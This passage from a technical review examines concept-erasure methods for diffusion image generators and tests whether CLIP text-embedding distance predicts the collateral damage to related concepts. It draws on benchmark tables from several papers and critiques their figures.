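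If the samples had matched words for cars, we would not expect pictures of frogs and horses to get worse. The calculation above predicts general damage from noise. However, Liu and colleagues give only the average over nine classes, not the result for each, so we can't tell whether the damage was general. The average would have fallen by the same 10.7 points if "truck" alone had dropped from about 99% to 3% and the other eight had not changed. In that case, the noise would have acted mainly on things close to cars, though still on the wrong ones.

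The full method performs well, with 4.82% for synonyms and 97.54% for everything else, but CIFAR-10 makes this separation fairly easy. Six of the nine other classes are animals, and only "truck" is closely related to a car, so broadening the erasure indiscriminately could remove "car" and still leave "frog" intact. A fairer control, which Liu and colleagues did not run, would remove every component towards a known synonym from the noise. If the synonyms still fell to around 3%, the samples could not have worked by finding them.

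"Automobile" is also a favourable example for RealEra, which beat MACE by more than nine points on that class's synonyms. Averaged over all ten classes, the difference was about two points, with RealEra leaving 8.37% of synonym pictures recognisable and MACE 10.53%. Liu and colleagues describe this as a 20.5% gain, which is a relative figure. RealEra also kept slightly less of the other classes, 95.91% against 97.35% for MACE. The "automobile" baseline is uncertain too, because the main results give 75.91% for the unedited model's synonyms and the breakdown gives 92.65%.

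Their tests on celebrities give another reason to doubt that a method must find neighbours to succeed on indirect prompts. The table shows how often a face recogniser identified Jennifer Lawrence in pictures generated from the prompt "A still of Katniss Everdeen in the Hunger Games", and how often it still recognised other celebrities in pictures generated from their own names.

| Method | Jennifer Lawrence, from the indirect prompt | Other celebrities |
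|---|---|---|
| Unedited model | 82.05 | 97.36 |
| UCE | 0 | 76.81 |
| ESD | 1.54 | 49.64 |
| MACE | 25.95 | 95.54 |
| RealEra | 11.57 | 92.14 |

UCE and ESD don't sample any neighbours, yet they remove her almost completely from a prompt that doesn't mention her name, because they do more damage in general. RealEra falls between them and MACE on both measures, which is consistent with its erasure being intermediate in breadth but well balanced.

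The results for Tom Cruise, the example Liu and colleagues use to introduce the problem, give weaker support. The unedited model produced his recognisable face in only 20.74% of pictures when given a prompt about Ethan Hunt. RealEra reduced this to 5.05%, about the same as MACE's 5.11%, while UCE and ESD reduced it to zero. For Leonardo DiCaprio and Mariah Carey, indirect prompts produced the person's face only about 1% of the time on the unedited model, so there was hardly anything to remove.

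### Random points against real names

*CRCE* contains a more direct test of random sampling, because one of its variants replaces real expressions with points from a sphere. Xue and colleagues divide the 15 coreferential concepts for each target into ten for training and five for testing, and do the same with the retained concepts. For "horse", the training list includes "war horse" and "pony", and the test list includes "wild horse" and "thoroughbred". At each training step, CRCE draws $M$ coreferential and $N$ retained concepts at random and minimises

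$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{ESD}}+\frac{1}{M}\sum_{c'}C_{c'}\,\|\epsilon_{\theta'}(c')-y_c\|^2+\frac{1}{N}\sum_{r}C_r\,\|\epsilon_{\theta'}(r)-\epsilon_\theta(r)\|^2$$

Here $y_c$ is the prediction that ESD trains the target towards, and $\mathcal{L}_{\text{ESD}}$ is ESD's loss. The first sum trains the coreferential concepts towards the same prediction as the target, and the second keeps the retained concepts as they were. The weight $C$ ranges from 1.0 down to 0.2, depending on how confident the language model that wrote the lists was in each entry. In a poster for the British Machine Vision Conference, Xue and colleagues write the first term as a generic erasure loss, so the same two sums could be added to methods other than ESD.

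After an edit with RealEra, Qwen2-VL, the vision-language model used to judge the pictures, still recognised the target in 48.88% of the object pictures. Xue and colleagues take this as evidence that assumptions about Euclidean closeness are not enough for erasure.

That figure is weak evidence about the method Liu and colleagues published, which left only 5.71% of the target recognisable on average in their own tests. Liu and colleagues had released no code, so Xue and colleagues rebuilt the sampling on top of ESD-x instead of using the original closed-form edit and LoRA training. They also used a different judge. Their version, ESD-x with random points added, erased the target far worse than plain ESD-x, which had left 3.33%.

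CRCE-Sphere gives a cleaner comparison because it keeps CRCE's loss but samples random points within a sphere, as RealEra does. All figures are percentages of pictures that Qwen2-VL recognised, and the coreferential and retained concepts are the ones held out from training.

| Category | Version | Target | Coreferential | Retained |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Objects | Unedited | 83.33 | 91.60 | 80.63 |
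| | ESD-x | 3.33 | 39.92 | 69.89 |
| | CRCE-Sphere | 26.67 | 62.40 | 84.84 |
| | CRCE | 1.25 | 26.31 | 79.56 |
| Fictional characters | Unedited | 88.33 | 30.13 | 86.75 |
| | ESD-x | 3.33 | 7.73 | 71.16 |
| | CRCE-Sphere | 20.00 | 12.00 | 79.47 |
| | CRCE | 0.00 | 7.46 | 80.25 |
| Celebrities | Unedited | 90.90 | 17.94 | 93.24 |
| | ESD-x | 1.81 | 10.76 | 68.37 |
| | CRCE-Sphere | 7.27 | 11.53 | 82.70 |
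| | CRCE | 1.81 | 1.29 | 87.02 |

CRCE removes the target and its coreferential concepts better than CRCE-Sphere in all three categories. But CRCE-Sphere scores higher on retained objects, with 84.84% against 79.56% for CRCE and 80.63% for the unedited model, although Xue and colleagues describe CRCE as ahead across the different metrics. A weaker erasure usually spares more, so CRCE-Sphere may score higher because it changed the model less, not because it protects the right concepts better. Testing this would require strengthening CRCE-Sphere until it erased the target as thoroughly as CRCE, then comparing the retained concepts.

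More surprisingly, CRCE-Sphere leaves more of the target and its coreferential concepts than ESD-x does in every category, although ESD-x uses no neighbours. Random points made the erasure weaker here, whereas they made it broader in the "automobile" test. This may be because of how RealEra chooses the points it preserves. Each is the target's own vector plus a shift, so unless the shift is large, training the model to respond to that point as before nearly amounts to protecting the target. In RealEra's closed-form stage, however, these points have only a tenth of the weight. The explanation also applies to CRCE-Sphere only if its preserved points were random too, which the variant's description doesn't specify.

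CRCE's advantage does not depend much on its settings. Xue and colleagues tried 16 combinations of $M$ and $N$ and chose five coreferential and three retained concepts per step, partly because that gave the lowest score on held-out coreferential objects. Because they used test results to choose the settings, the 26.31% score somewhat overstates CRCE's performance, but even the worst combination scored 55.80%, below CRCE-Sphere's 62.40%. Giving every concept the same weight raised the score only to 36.00%, so most of the gain comes from using real expressions rather than from the certainty weights.

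Oddly, in those 16 results, between 48% and 56% of the held-out coreferential pictures remained recognisable whenever $M$ and $N$ were equal, compared with 26% to 38% otherwise. Xue and colleagues attribute the poor result at $M = N = 10$ to interference between too many examples, but the result at $M = N = 1$ was just as poor. A fault in the code or the records seems more likely.

Other figures may also be unreliable. Three of the five celebrity scores for the rebuilt RealEra match those for CRCE-Sphere to two decimal places. The first version of the paper, from March 2025, also lists 72.60% for the rebuilt RealEra on both held-out coreferential objects and held-out retained objects. That version cites the rise from 72.60% to 84.84% as a benefit of CRCE's loss, although the lower number looks like a copying error.

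### What the comparison leaves untested

The contrast between CRCE and CRCE-Sphere supports using real expressions instead of random points. It doesn't show that distances between real expressions are misleading, because neither version used distance to choose among them. A third version could have trained on the ten words or phrases closest to the target in CLIP's space. In the "dog" table, eight of the ten closest were coreferential, so this version might have done nearly as well as one that used a language model's list, or it might have failed by erasing "cat". Xue and colleagues would need to test it before blaming CLIP's geometry rather than the random sampling.

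An erasure can also spread too far when it uses real expressions. When Xue and colleagues erased the Joker, one of the expressions used to refer to him was "Gotham City antagonist", and afterwards the model could no longer generate Batman. They attribute this to a strong association between Gotham City and Batman in Stable Diffusion itself.

The distances in the "dog" table also can't tell us what lies inside RealEra's sphere, although Xue and colleagues use them to draw a diagram of it. Those distances are consistent with vectors scaled to length 1, while RealEra perturbs the unscaled vectors of the conditioning sequence. Two vectors with a cosine of 0.912 are 0.42 apart at length 1 and about 11.6 apart at length 27.7, so a radius measured in one space can't be carried directly over to the other. Changing a word also shifts the vector at each later position in the sequence by a different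 amount. Even if a sample landed on the vector for "puppy" at one position, the vectors at the following positions would have to match too before the U-Net received the same input as for the word "puppy".

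## Does CLIP distance predict which other concepts an erasure damages?

CLIP distance predicts the damage only roughly. Retained concepts close to the target are usually damaged more than distant ones, so Xue and colleagues had good reason to fill their test lists with close ones. But one erasure method can leave a nearby concept intact while another removes it, and erasing A can harm B far more than erasing B harms A. CLIP distance can't explain either difference, because the distance between two concepts is the same whichever method is used and whichever concept is erased.

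### Erasing one concept at a time

Bui and colleagues mapped the damage with a test set they call NetFive. It contains 25 of ImageNet's classes in five groups of five: dogs, vehicles, musical instruments, buildings and equipment. They erased one concept at a time, using the empty prompt as the anchor, and then generated 500 images for each of the 25. An image counted as a success if ResNet-50, an image classifier, had the right concept among its five best guesses. If $G_0(j)$ is the success rate for concept $j$ in the original model and $G_e(j)$ the rate after erasing concept $e$, the damage is

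$$\Delta(e,j)=G_0(j)-G_e(j)$$

Erasing "English springer" reduced the success rate for springers to zero. The rates for the other four dog breeds also fell sharply, while those for most of the vehicles, instruments and buildings hardly changed. Erasing other concepts from these groups also did strong damage inside the target's own group and little outside it. Erasing Taylor Swift, Van Gogh, guns or nudity did little damage to any of the groups.

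The exceptions were "bell cote" (a small structure that holds church bells) and "oboe", which were damaged no matter which concept was erased. The original model already drew both badly, with success rates of around 60%, compared with close to 100% for most other concepts. On Stable Diffusion 2.1, the two exceptions were "bell cote" and "projector". Distance from the target can't explain this damage, because erasing either near or distant concepts caused it.

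Part of the explanation may be how the test counts damage. Suppose that image quality for each concept follows a bell curve, and that the classifier recognises every image above some threshold. An edit that lowers quality by half a standard deviation could then cut the success rate from 60% to 40% for one concept, but only from 99% to 97% for a concept that the model already draws well. When Bui and colleagues looked at the classifier's confidence instead of its success rate, they found weak effects outside the target's group, so the damage is less local than the success rates suggest. But this can't be the whole explanation, because the target's neighbours also started near 100% and still fell a long way.

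Bui and colleagues chose the neighbours in NetFive from the classifier's guesses, not by distance in CLIP's space. For 500 images of English springers, the classifier's ten best guesses included "Clumber spaniel" 315 times and "Border collie" 39 times. Their experiment therefore shows that erasure damages concepts whose pictures look like those of the erased concept. They use CLIP text similarity only to shortlist candidate anchors for their own erasure method, and they don't compare that similarity with the damage.

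The pattern was also less consistent when they erased all 25 concepts at once with ESD. The 25 similar concepts they tested, such as "Chihuahua" and "hyena" for the dogs, lost an average of 36 percentage points, and the 50 general ones lost 19. But the concepts similar to dogs lost only 6 points, while fruit lost 18 and furniture 32. When they used UCE instead, almost nothing in any group was recognisable.

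### Why damage can differ in the two directions

Bui and colleagues found that in NetFive, erasing concept A harmed concept B less than erasing B harmed A. Cosine similarity and Euclidean distance are the same in both directions, so any formula that predicts damage from them alone must give the same answer for both. If erasing A does 10 points of damage to B and erasing B does 40 to A, the best single prediction is 25, which is wrong by 15 points each way.

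A symmetric distance could still correctly rank each target's neighbours by how much the erasure harms them, which is enough for choosing what to protect. But it can't do this for every target if the damage is cyclic. Suppose that erasing A harms B more than C, erasing B harms C more than A, and erasing C harms A more than B. To match all three rankings, the distance AB would have to be smaller than AC, AC smaller than BC, and BC smaller than AB, which is impossible.

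Some of the asymmetry may simply come from fragile concepts. "Oboe" suffers when "church" is erased, but erasing "oboe" need not harm "church". Some targets may also take a stronger edit to remove than others. A simple model with both effects is

$$\Delta(e,j)\approx a_e\,s(e,j)\,v_j$$

where $s$ is a symmetric similarity, $a_e$ the strength of the edit and $v_j$ the fragility of the other concept. This model can be tested. For any three concepts it predicts that

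$$\Delta(A,B)\,\Delta(B,C)\,\Delta(C,A)=\Delta(B,A)\,\Delta(C,B)\,\Delta(A,C)$$

because both sides contain the same nine factors. Bui and colleagues did not run such a test, so we don't know whether a symmetric similarity with these two corrections would fit their results. Sampling error also creates some asymmetry. With 500 images per concept, the damage to a concept that starts near 60% is uncertain by about 6 points either way.

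UCE's formula shows how a symmetric overlap can cause asymmetric damage. Write $P=\sum_p pp^{\top}$ for the preserved vectors alone, and assume that $P$ has an inverse. When UCE erases $c$, the amount by which it moves another concept $q$, as a share of the movement of $c$ itself, simplifies to

$$\frac{|c^{\top}P^{-1}q|}{c^{\top}P^{-1}c}$$

Swapping the two concepts leaves the numerator unchanged, but the denominator depends on which one is erased. Suppose the numerator is 0.3 and the denominator is 0.5 for A and 1.5 for B. Erasing A then moves B 60% as much as it moves A, while erasing B moves A 20% as much as it moves B. The denominator is large for a concept unlike anything on the preserved list, so with equal overlap, erasing such a concept moves the other one less relative to itself. NetFive's erasures worked on noise predictions and not on this equation, so the formula illustrates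 a possible mechanism but doesn't explain those results.

### Measuring damage against CLIP distance

*Side Effects of Erasing Concepts from Diffusion Models* (Saha, Saha et al., 2025) directly compares damage with CLIP text distance. Its benchmark has 79 everyday objects in 11 categories. Each object can take a size, a colour and a material, which gives 64 prompts per object, from "car" to "small red wooden car", and 5,056 prompts in total. The researchers generated four images per prompt with Stable Diffusion 1.4, before and after erasure.

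They tested UCE, ESD, MACE, RECE, SPM and AdvUnlearn. RECE extends UCE by searching for embeddings that bring the erased concept back and removing those too, SPM inserts small adapters into the model, and AdvUnlearn trains the model against adversarial prompts.

The benchmark uses two distances. One is the cosine between the CLIP text embeddings of the prompt and the target. The other is an edit distance, the number of attributes that must be added, removed or changed to get from one to the other, so "red car" is one step from "car" and "small red wooden car" is three. The two are not independent, because adding words to a prompt usually changes its embedding. The written definition of edit distance doesn't specify how to count a change of object, such as from "red car" to "red bus".

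On both measures, retained concepts close to the target were recognisable less often than distant ones. This is the best evidence that CLIP distance is related to damage, although Saha and colleagues only plot the trend and don't quantify its strength.

The same pattern held for variants of the target that should have been erased. Those closest to the target were recognisable least often, and those further away tended to survive. For example, every method shown removed "a bird" but still drew "a red bird". An edit's effect therefore weakens with distance whether or not the concept is meant to be erased, so CLIP distance can roughly predict how strongly an edit will affect a prompt, but not whether it should.

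Erasing a concept can heavily damage a close neighbour, as happened to "wine glass" when Saha and colleagues erased "cup". The table shows the percentage of images in which CLIP recognised each object before and after the erasure.

| Method | "Cup" | "Wine glass" |
|---|---|---|
| Unedited | 92.35 | 91.17 |
| UCE | 9.89 | 47.38 |
| RECE | 8.21 | 45.12 |
| MACE | 9.55 | 43.30 |
| SPM | 9.57 | 41.46 |

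Erasing a whole category had the opposite problem. After each method erased "vehicle", prompts for cars, buses and other kinds of vehicle still produced recognisable vehicles in 92% to 95% of images, compared with 96% before. In seven of the 11 categories, the figure stayed above 80% under every method. (Saha and colleagues count eight, but in their own results accessories and electronics both drop below 80% under some methods.)

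The largest falls were for "kitchen", from 95% to between 59% and 66%, and "indoor", from 86% to between 57% and 62%. Both words describe a setting rather than a kind of object. The judge had to recognise the category, so it may have stopped counting a fork on a plain background as "kitchen" even if the fork itself was drawn well.

Some damage had little to do with distance between concepts. Saha and colleagues also used prompts that paired the target and its attribute with an unrelated object, such as a large couch and a donut. The attribute appeared on the unrelated object in 35% of the original model's images, and in 52% to 61% of images after erasure. Erasing "couch" could therefore produce a large donut.

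As with the oboe, the benchmark's scores after erasure need to be compared with the scores before it. Saha and colleagues list "fork", "bed" and "toaster" as easy to erase because UCE left 10% to 11% of their images recognisable, against about 35% for "car", "couch" and "teddy bear". But before any edit, 37% to 38% of images of the easy objects were recognisable, against 95% to 97% for the hard ones. UCE therefore left about 27% of the original success rate for the easy objects and 36% for the hard ones, a much smaller difference than in the scores after erasure alone.

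### One target, five methods

In *Erasing More Than Intended?*, Amara, Humayun and colleagues (2025) built EraseBench, a benchmark of more than 100 concepts. For each concept to be erased, they used a language model and ImageNet's hierarchy to find paraphrases, which should be erased too, and similar concepts, which should remain. They generated at least 100 images per concept and used CLIP to classify them. The table gives the share of images in which CLIP recognised the prompted concept after each method erased "cat".

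| Prompt | Original | ESD | UCE | Receler | MACE | AdvUnlearn |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| "cat" | 1.00 | 0.14 | 0.47 | 0.05 | 0.07 | 0.19 |
| "kitten" | 1.00 | 0.29 | 0.73 | 0.02 | 0.31 | 0.87 |
| "British Shorthair" | 0.90 | 0.47 | 0.64 | 0.14 | 0.45 | 0.37 |
| "lynx" | 0.94 | 0.75 | 0.69 | 0.12 | 0.69 | 0.74 |
| "tiger" | 1.00 | 0.94 | 0.90 | 0.27 | 0.86 | 0.99 |
| "panther" | 0.84 | 0.42 | 0.68 | 0.15 | 0.45 | 0.77 |
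| "house" | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |

All five methods started from the same model, so the distance between "cat" and "tiger" was the same for each. Yet "tiger" stayed at 0.94 after ESD and fell to 0.27 after Receler. ESD also failed to remove nearly half of the British Shorthairs, a breed of cat. Receler removed most of the British Shorthairs and most of the tigers but did not affect "house".

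The methods differ in which concepts they damage most as well as in how far the damage spreads, so a single ranking by CLIP distance can't fit them all. ESD removed "kitten" more thoroughly than "British Shorthair", while AdvUnlearn left most of the kittens and removed most of the British Shorthairs.

Which retained concept suffers more can also depend on the erasure method. When Amara and colleagues erased "goat" with UCE, "sheep" fell from 0.99 to 0.37, while "ibex" fell only from 0.46 to 0.40. With AdvUnlearn, "sheep" stayed at 0.95 and "ibex" fell to 0.14. Because the order reversed, no fixed measure of distance, in CLIP's space or any other, can make the closer concept the more damaged one under both methods.

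Receler's result for "cat" is unusually bad. Across ten targets with visually similar neighbours, it kept 65.4% of the similar concepts recognisable, about the same as ESD's 65.9%. It also removed the targets better than ESD did. UCE kept 82.7%, close to the original model's 85.0%, but left 41.8% of the target images recognisable. The strength of the edit can therefore matter as much as the choice of neighbour.

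Erasing targets together can also give a different result from erasing them one at a time. When Saha and colleagues erased "couch" and its 63 variants all at once, the edited models still generated couches. Erasing the variants one after another worked better, although the distances between the prompts were the same.

The two benchmarks give different results for how far the damage spreads. Amara and colleagues found no loss for "house" or "hot air balloon" after erasing "cat", "goat" or "seal". In Saha and colleagues' benchmark, even the least damaging method, UCE, left only 67% of images of retained concepts recognisable, and most of those concepts had little to do with the target. Most prompts in that benchmark include two or three attributes, which may make them easier to disrupt, but the original model handled the same prompts correctly 92% of the time.

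### Shared looks, shared words and shared weights

Even where damage follows CLIP distance, the distance may not be the cause. Erasing "horse" could damage "donkey" for several reasons, most of which would also put the two words close together in CLIP's embedding space.

The U-Net may draw donkeys and horses with the same learned features, such as hooves and a long muzzle, so suppressing those features harms both. CLIP learned from similar pictures, so it would also place the two words close together. Visual similarity would then explain both the damage and the short text distance. NetFive fits this explanation because its neighbours were chosen to look alike.

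Shared words may also cause damage. After erasing "blue couch", every method that Saha and colleagues illustrate failed to draw a blue chair. After erasing "green broccoli", they failed to draw a green handbag, which has little in common with broccoli apart from the word "green". But these are single examples, and in another, the models had trouble drawing a "red clock" after "large bed" was erased, though the two phrases share no words. NetFive's vehicles ("garbage truck", "moving van", "fire engine", "ambulance" and "school bus") also have no words in common, yet erasing one still damages others.

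All prompts also pass through the same weights. UCE's formula shows that the geometry of the text vectors is a cause of damage, but the cosine between pooled embeddings can miss the overlap responsible for it.

Wang, Ebrahimpour-Boroojeny and colleagues (2026), in *You Can't Have It Both Ways*, recorded the U-Net's cross-attention activations for different prompts at one layer and one denoising step. For each target concept, they calculated the share of its activations that lie near those of a neighbouring concept, where "near" means within the typical distance between two of the target's own activations. This overlap, which they call $\hat\kappa$, was 0.89 for "dog", 0.77 for "cat" and 0.27 for "castle".

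More overlap went with more damage. After an aggressive method called STEREO, the score for preserving the target's neighbours fell steadily as overlap rose, from 31.96 for "castle" to 1.81 for "dog". Wang and colleagues also prove a lower limit on the damage, under assumptions about how smoothly the images change with the activations:

$$\gamma\ \geq\ \frac{\kappa\,(1-\varepsilon)}{L}$$

Here $\gamma$ bounds the average shift in other concepts' activations, $\varepsilon$ is the highest chance that the model still draws the target, and $L$ is the maximum rate at which that chance can change with the activations. With the same $\varepsilon$ and $L$, the minimum for "dog" is about 3.3 times that for "castle".

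Unlike cosine similarity, this overlap depends on the direction of comparison. If the region for "pony" lay entirely inside a larger region for "horse", all of "pony" would overlap with "horse" but only part of "horse" with "pony". The measure could therefore account for damage that is greater in one direction than the other. But it combines all of a target's neighbours into one number, so it predicts which erasures will do the most damage but not which neighbours they will damage. Also, four of the five highlighted targets are animals, and the fifth, "castle", is the only one with a low overlap.

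Wang and colleagues then looked for the same overlap in the text embeddings. In SDXL, which uses CLIP, nine of ten concepts overlapped with others. In FLUX, which uses T5, they measured no overlap for any of the five targets, yet erasure still damaged neighbouring concepts selectively. This is the strongest evidence against text distance as the general cause, but they treat the comparison as descriptive because the two generators differ in much more than their text encoders.

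Pairs of things that go together without looking alike could help to separate the effect of association from that of visual similarity. Amara and colleagues found that the score for "saucer" fell only from 0.87 to 0.80 after Receler erased "cup", but the score for "key" fell from 0.98 to 0.30 after it erased "lock". So the damage can differ widely between pairs of closely associated words, and it can be large even when the things they name look different. A better test would measure CLIP distances for many such pairs and for pairs that look alike but rarely go together.

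### When CLIP is also the judge

Many of these studies use CLIP to decide whether an image shows a concept. This is a problem for testing whether CLIP distances predict damage, because a bias in CLIP could affect both the distances and the measured damage.

In *Erasing Undesirable Concepts in Diffusion Models with Adversarial Preservation* (2024), Bui, Vuong and colleagues measured damage to a concept by the fall in its CLIP score, the similarity between an image and the concept's name. They generated 200 images per concept before and after each edit. Erasing "nudity" affected concepts such as "naked", "women" and "person" most, and had little effect on "bamboo". Erasing "garbage truck" mainly harmed "boat", "car" and "bus".

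This looks like damage to semantic neighbours, but a CLIP score could show the same pattern if every picture had changed in the same way. Suppose an edit moves the CLIP vector of each image from $u$ to $u-\alpha t$, where $t$ is the target's text vector and $\alpha$ is the size of the change. Ignoring the small effect of rescaling the vectors, the score for a concept with text vector $v$ falls by

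$$u\cdot v-(u-\alpha t)\cdot v=\alpha\,t\cdot v=\alpha\cos(t,v)$$

The measured damage is then exactly proportional to CLIP text similarity, even though all the images changed by the same amount. A picture that still plainly shows a woman could score lower because she is wearing more clothes. Using CLIP to choose the best label for each image reduces this problem, since the result changes only if another label scores higher, but the same shift still lowers the scores of labels close to the target most.

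Evaluations with other models suggest that the local pattern is real. NetFive measured damage with ResNet-50, which doesn't use CLIP's text space, and found strong damage among neighbours. But this test has its own circularity, because NetFive also used ResNet-50 to choose those neighbours.

Saha and colleagues compared CLIP as a judge with Qwen2.5-VL, BLIP and Florence-2, three models that answer questions about images. For every erasure method, the four judges' average scores on retained concepts were within three percentage points of one another, and all four ranked the six methods in the same order. The plots of damage against distance use two of the judges, at least one of which isn't CLIP, and the trend appears with both. The trend is therefore unlikely to exist only because CLIP was the judge.

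Amara and colleagues also used Gecko, a system that breaks a prompt into questions and has a Gemini model answer them from the image. On questions about whether visually similar objects were present, the original model scored 89.0%, AdvUnlearn 83.1%, UCE 80.3% and MACE 67.1%. These scores seem to contradict their CLIP averages over ten targets, where UCE preserved similar concepts best and AdvUnlearn worst.

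The disagreement probably comes from the choice of targets. Gecko's test covered only four, and only two of them, "cat" and "goat", had visually similar objects. Averaging the published CLIP results for concepts similar to those two gives 0.75 for AdvUnlearn, 0.67 for UCE and 0.64 for MACE, the same order as Gecko's. So CLIP and Gecko give broadly similar rankings for the same targets, and a method's ranking depends on which concept it erases.

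CLIP can still be unreliable on individual concepts. Before any edit, it recognised "goat" in only 37% of the images generated from the prompt "goat", but it recognised "Nubian goat" in 98% of the images generated from "Nubian goat". After UCE erased "seal", recognition of seals rose from 53% to 74%. CLIP may have labelled some ordinary goats "Nubian goat" and some ordinary seals "harbor seal" because the labels overlap. A change in one of these scores is therefore poor evidence of how erasing one concept affects another.

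Recognition rates also don't measure damage that leaves the object identifiable. Amara and colleagues used a model trained on human feedback to score images for freedom from visible distortions. Erasing "cat" with UCE, MACE or AdvUnlearn lowered the score from 88 to between 72 and 75. They also showed 11 people pairs of images of retained concepts, one from the original model and one from the model edited with UCE. People preferred the originals for overall quality and found them less distorted, but were closer to neutral about which image better matched its label. Amara and colleagues did not compare the distortion scores or the human preferences with CLIP distance, so it is unclear whether concepts closer to the erased one also have more of this kind of damage.

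## Can a concept be removed by subtracting a direction from the embedding?

Subtraction works well for some concepts. *Semantic Surgery* (Xiong, Liu and colleagues, 2025) removed everyday objects, artists' styles and celebrities from Stable Diffusion 1.4's images by subtracting vectors from the prompt's embedding, with little harm to images from other prompts. But it uses cosine similarity to decide when to subtract, so it can still decide wrongly when similarity doesn't reflect meaning.

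### Directions and neighbourhoods

The method assumes that adding a concept to a prompt shifts the embedding by about the same vector, whatever else the prompt contains. The best-known example comes from word embeddings, where "king" minus "man" plus "woman" lands near "queen". If this linear assumption holds, the shift from "a beach" to "a dog on a beach" is roughly the shift from the empty prompt to "dog", and subtracting it removes the dog concept.

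The assumption that a concept corresponds to a direction is different from the assumption that nearby vectors have related meanings, and either can hold without the other. Suppose a word's first coordinate records how much it refers to dogs and its second records how rare it is, with "dog" at (1, 0), "hound" at (1, 3) and "cat" at (0, 0). "Dog" is closer to "cat" than to "hound", but setting the first coordinate to zero still removes the dog meaning from both "dog" and "hound".

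In another invented space, "a sofa" is at (10, 0) and "a dog on a sofa" at (10, 1), while "a beach" is at (0, 10) and "a dog on a beach" at (1, 10). Each scene is close to its version with a dog, so nearby points have related meanings. But adding the dog shifts the sofa embedding by (0, 1) and the beach embedding by (1, 0), and these shifts are at right angles. Subtracting the sofa shift from "a dog on a beach" gives (1, 9), which still contains the full beach shift.

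A method can remove a direction $d$ from a vector $x$ by subtraction or by projection:

$$x'=x-\rho\,d\qquad\qquad x'=x-\frac{x\cdot d}{\|d\|^2}\,d$$

Subtraction requires choosing an amount $\rho$ of the direction $d$ to remove, whereas projection removes the embedding's entire component along $d$. Projection doesn't require deciding whether the concept is present, but it also changes prompts without the concept if their embeddings have any component along $d$. The offset that all CLIP text embeddings share could give nearly every prompt such a component.

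### How Semantic Surgery works

Semantic Surgery edits the conditioning sequence before the U-Net receives it and leaves the model's weights alone. Write $e$ for the embedding of the user's prompt, $e_c$ for that of the target concept and $e_\varnothing$ for that of the empty prompt. The edited embedding is

$$e'=e-\hat\rho\,(e_c-e_\varnothing)$$

where $\hat\rho$ estimates how strongly the concept is present. Taking the difference between two embeddings is sensible, because any offset they share cancels out.

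Each symbol stands for a whole sequence of vectors, so the subtraction happens position by position. "Dog" in the one-word prompt therefore lines up with "a" in "a photo of a dog". The linear assumption is more plausible at the padding positions after the prompt, where every vector can reflect the complete prompt.

To estimate $\hat\rho$, Xiong and colleagues calculate a cosine and pass it through an S-shaped function:

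$$\alpha=\cos(e,\;e_c-e_\varnothing),\qquad \hat\rho=\frac{1}{1+e^{-(\alpha-\beta)/\gamma}}$$

(The $e$ in the denominator on the right is the mathematical constant.) They set $\gamma$ to 0.02 and skip the subtraction when $\hat\rho$ is below 0.5, which happens when $\alpha$ is below the threshold $\beta$. This makes the subtraction nearly all-or-nothing, since a cosine 0.05 above the threshold already gives a strength of 0.92.

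If the three embeddings have equal length, the cosine simplifies to

$$\alpha=\frac{\cos(e,e_c)-\cos(e,e_\varnothing)}{\sqrt{2\,(1-\cos(e_c,e_\varnothing))}}$$

Semantic Surgery relies on linear directions to remove a concept and on similarity to detect it. The switch that detects the concept compares the prompt's similarity to the target with its similarity to the empty prompt.

Xiong and colleagues tested the detector on the concepts "chair", "nude", "Van Gogh" and "red". For each, they generated 100 prompts that named the concept, 100 that used a variant, such as "seat" for "chair", and 100 that substituted something unrelated of the same type, such as "lamp". The variants scored about as high as the concept itself, and the substitutes scored clearly lower, so CLIP's geometry does help to find synonyms. But a lamp is easy to distinguish from a chair, and a closer substitute such as "sofa"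 would be a harder test.

Erasing several concepts is harder because their directions overlap. Removing "gull" and "sparrow" separately subtracts twice what all birds have in common. Semantic Surgery instead joins the detected concepts into one prompt, such as "gull, sparrow", and subtracts the difference between its embedding and the empty prompt's. The highest individual $\hat\rho$ sets the strength of the subtraction. In one example, Xiong and colleagues erased both animals from "dog and cat playing together". The joint method produced an image of children playing, while subtracting the sum of the separate directions produced a muddled image.

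### When a neighbour triggers the subtraction

A two-dimensional example shows how the detector can fail. The empty prompt is at (0, 0), "dog" is at (1, 0), and the threshold is 0.7.

| Prompt | Embedding | Cosine with the "dog" direction | Strength applied | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "dog" | (1, 0) | 1.0 | 1.00 | (0, 0) |
| "cat" | (0.8, 0.6) | 0.8 | 0.99 | (−0.19, 0.6) |
| "service dog" | (0.6, 0.8) | 0.6 | 0 | (0.6, 0.8) |

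"Cat" is close enough to "dog" to trigger the subtraction, and the resulting embedding has a cosine similarity of only 0.33 with the original. "Service dog" falls below the threshold and is left unchanged. A threshold below 0.6 would change both embeddings, and one above 0.8 would change neither. No threshold changes "service dog" without also changing "cat", just as no sphere around "dog" separated the two lists in Xue and colleagues' table.

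The same trade-off appears in mild form in tests with real prompts. Xiong and colleagues erased each of the ten CIFAR-10 classes in turn and tested the results with simple prompts and with paraphrases, such as "A sleek jetliner soaring through clear skies" for "airplane". The table gives the average percentage of pictures in which an object detector, OWL-ViT, found the class. The cut-off is the lowest $\hat\rho$ that triggers a subtraction, normally 0.5.

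| Version | Target, simple prompts | Target, paraphrases | Nine other classes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unedited model | 99.10 | 87.20 | 87.33 |
| UCE | 2.30 | 28.20 | 85.50 |
| MACE | 0.40 | 13.80 | 79.09 |
| Receler | 2.50 | 10.00 | 81.58 |
| Semantic Surgery, cut-off 0.95 | 4.5 | 24.2 | 88.40 |
| Semantic Surgery, cut-off 0.5 | 4.0 | 6.4 | 87.38 |
| Semantic Surgery, cut-off 0.05 | 4.0 | 3.5 | 84.90 |
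| Semantic Surgery with image check | 1.5 | 2.0 | 85.56 |

Lowering the cut-off from 0.95 to 0.05 has about the same effect as lowering the cosine threshold by 0.12. It raises the share of paraphrases removed by 20.7 points and reduces recognition of the other classes by 3.5 points. At the normal setting, the method removes more paraphrases than any competing method and leaves the other classes as recognisable as before.

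### How strong is the case for subtraction?

These results are some of the best evidence that CLIP's text geometry is useful for erasure. The results for people are more impressive, because the method had to tell one famous name from another, which is a finer distinction than telling airplanes from frogs. After Xiong and colleagues erased 100 celebrities at once, a face recogniser identified the erased celebrities in about 0.5% of their pictures and 100 other celebrities in about 93.6% of theirs. The overall score, which combines erasure and preservation, was 0.965, compared with 0.892 for MACE and 0.554 for UCE.

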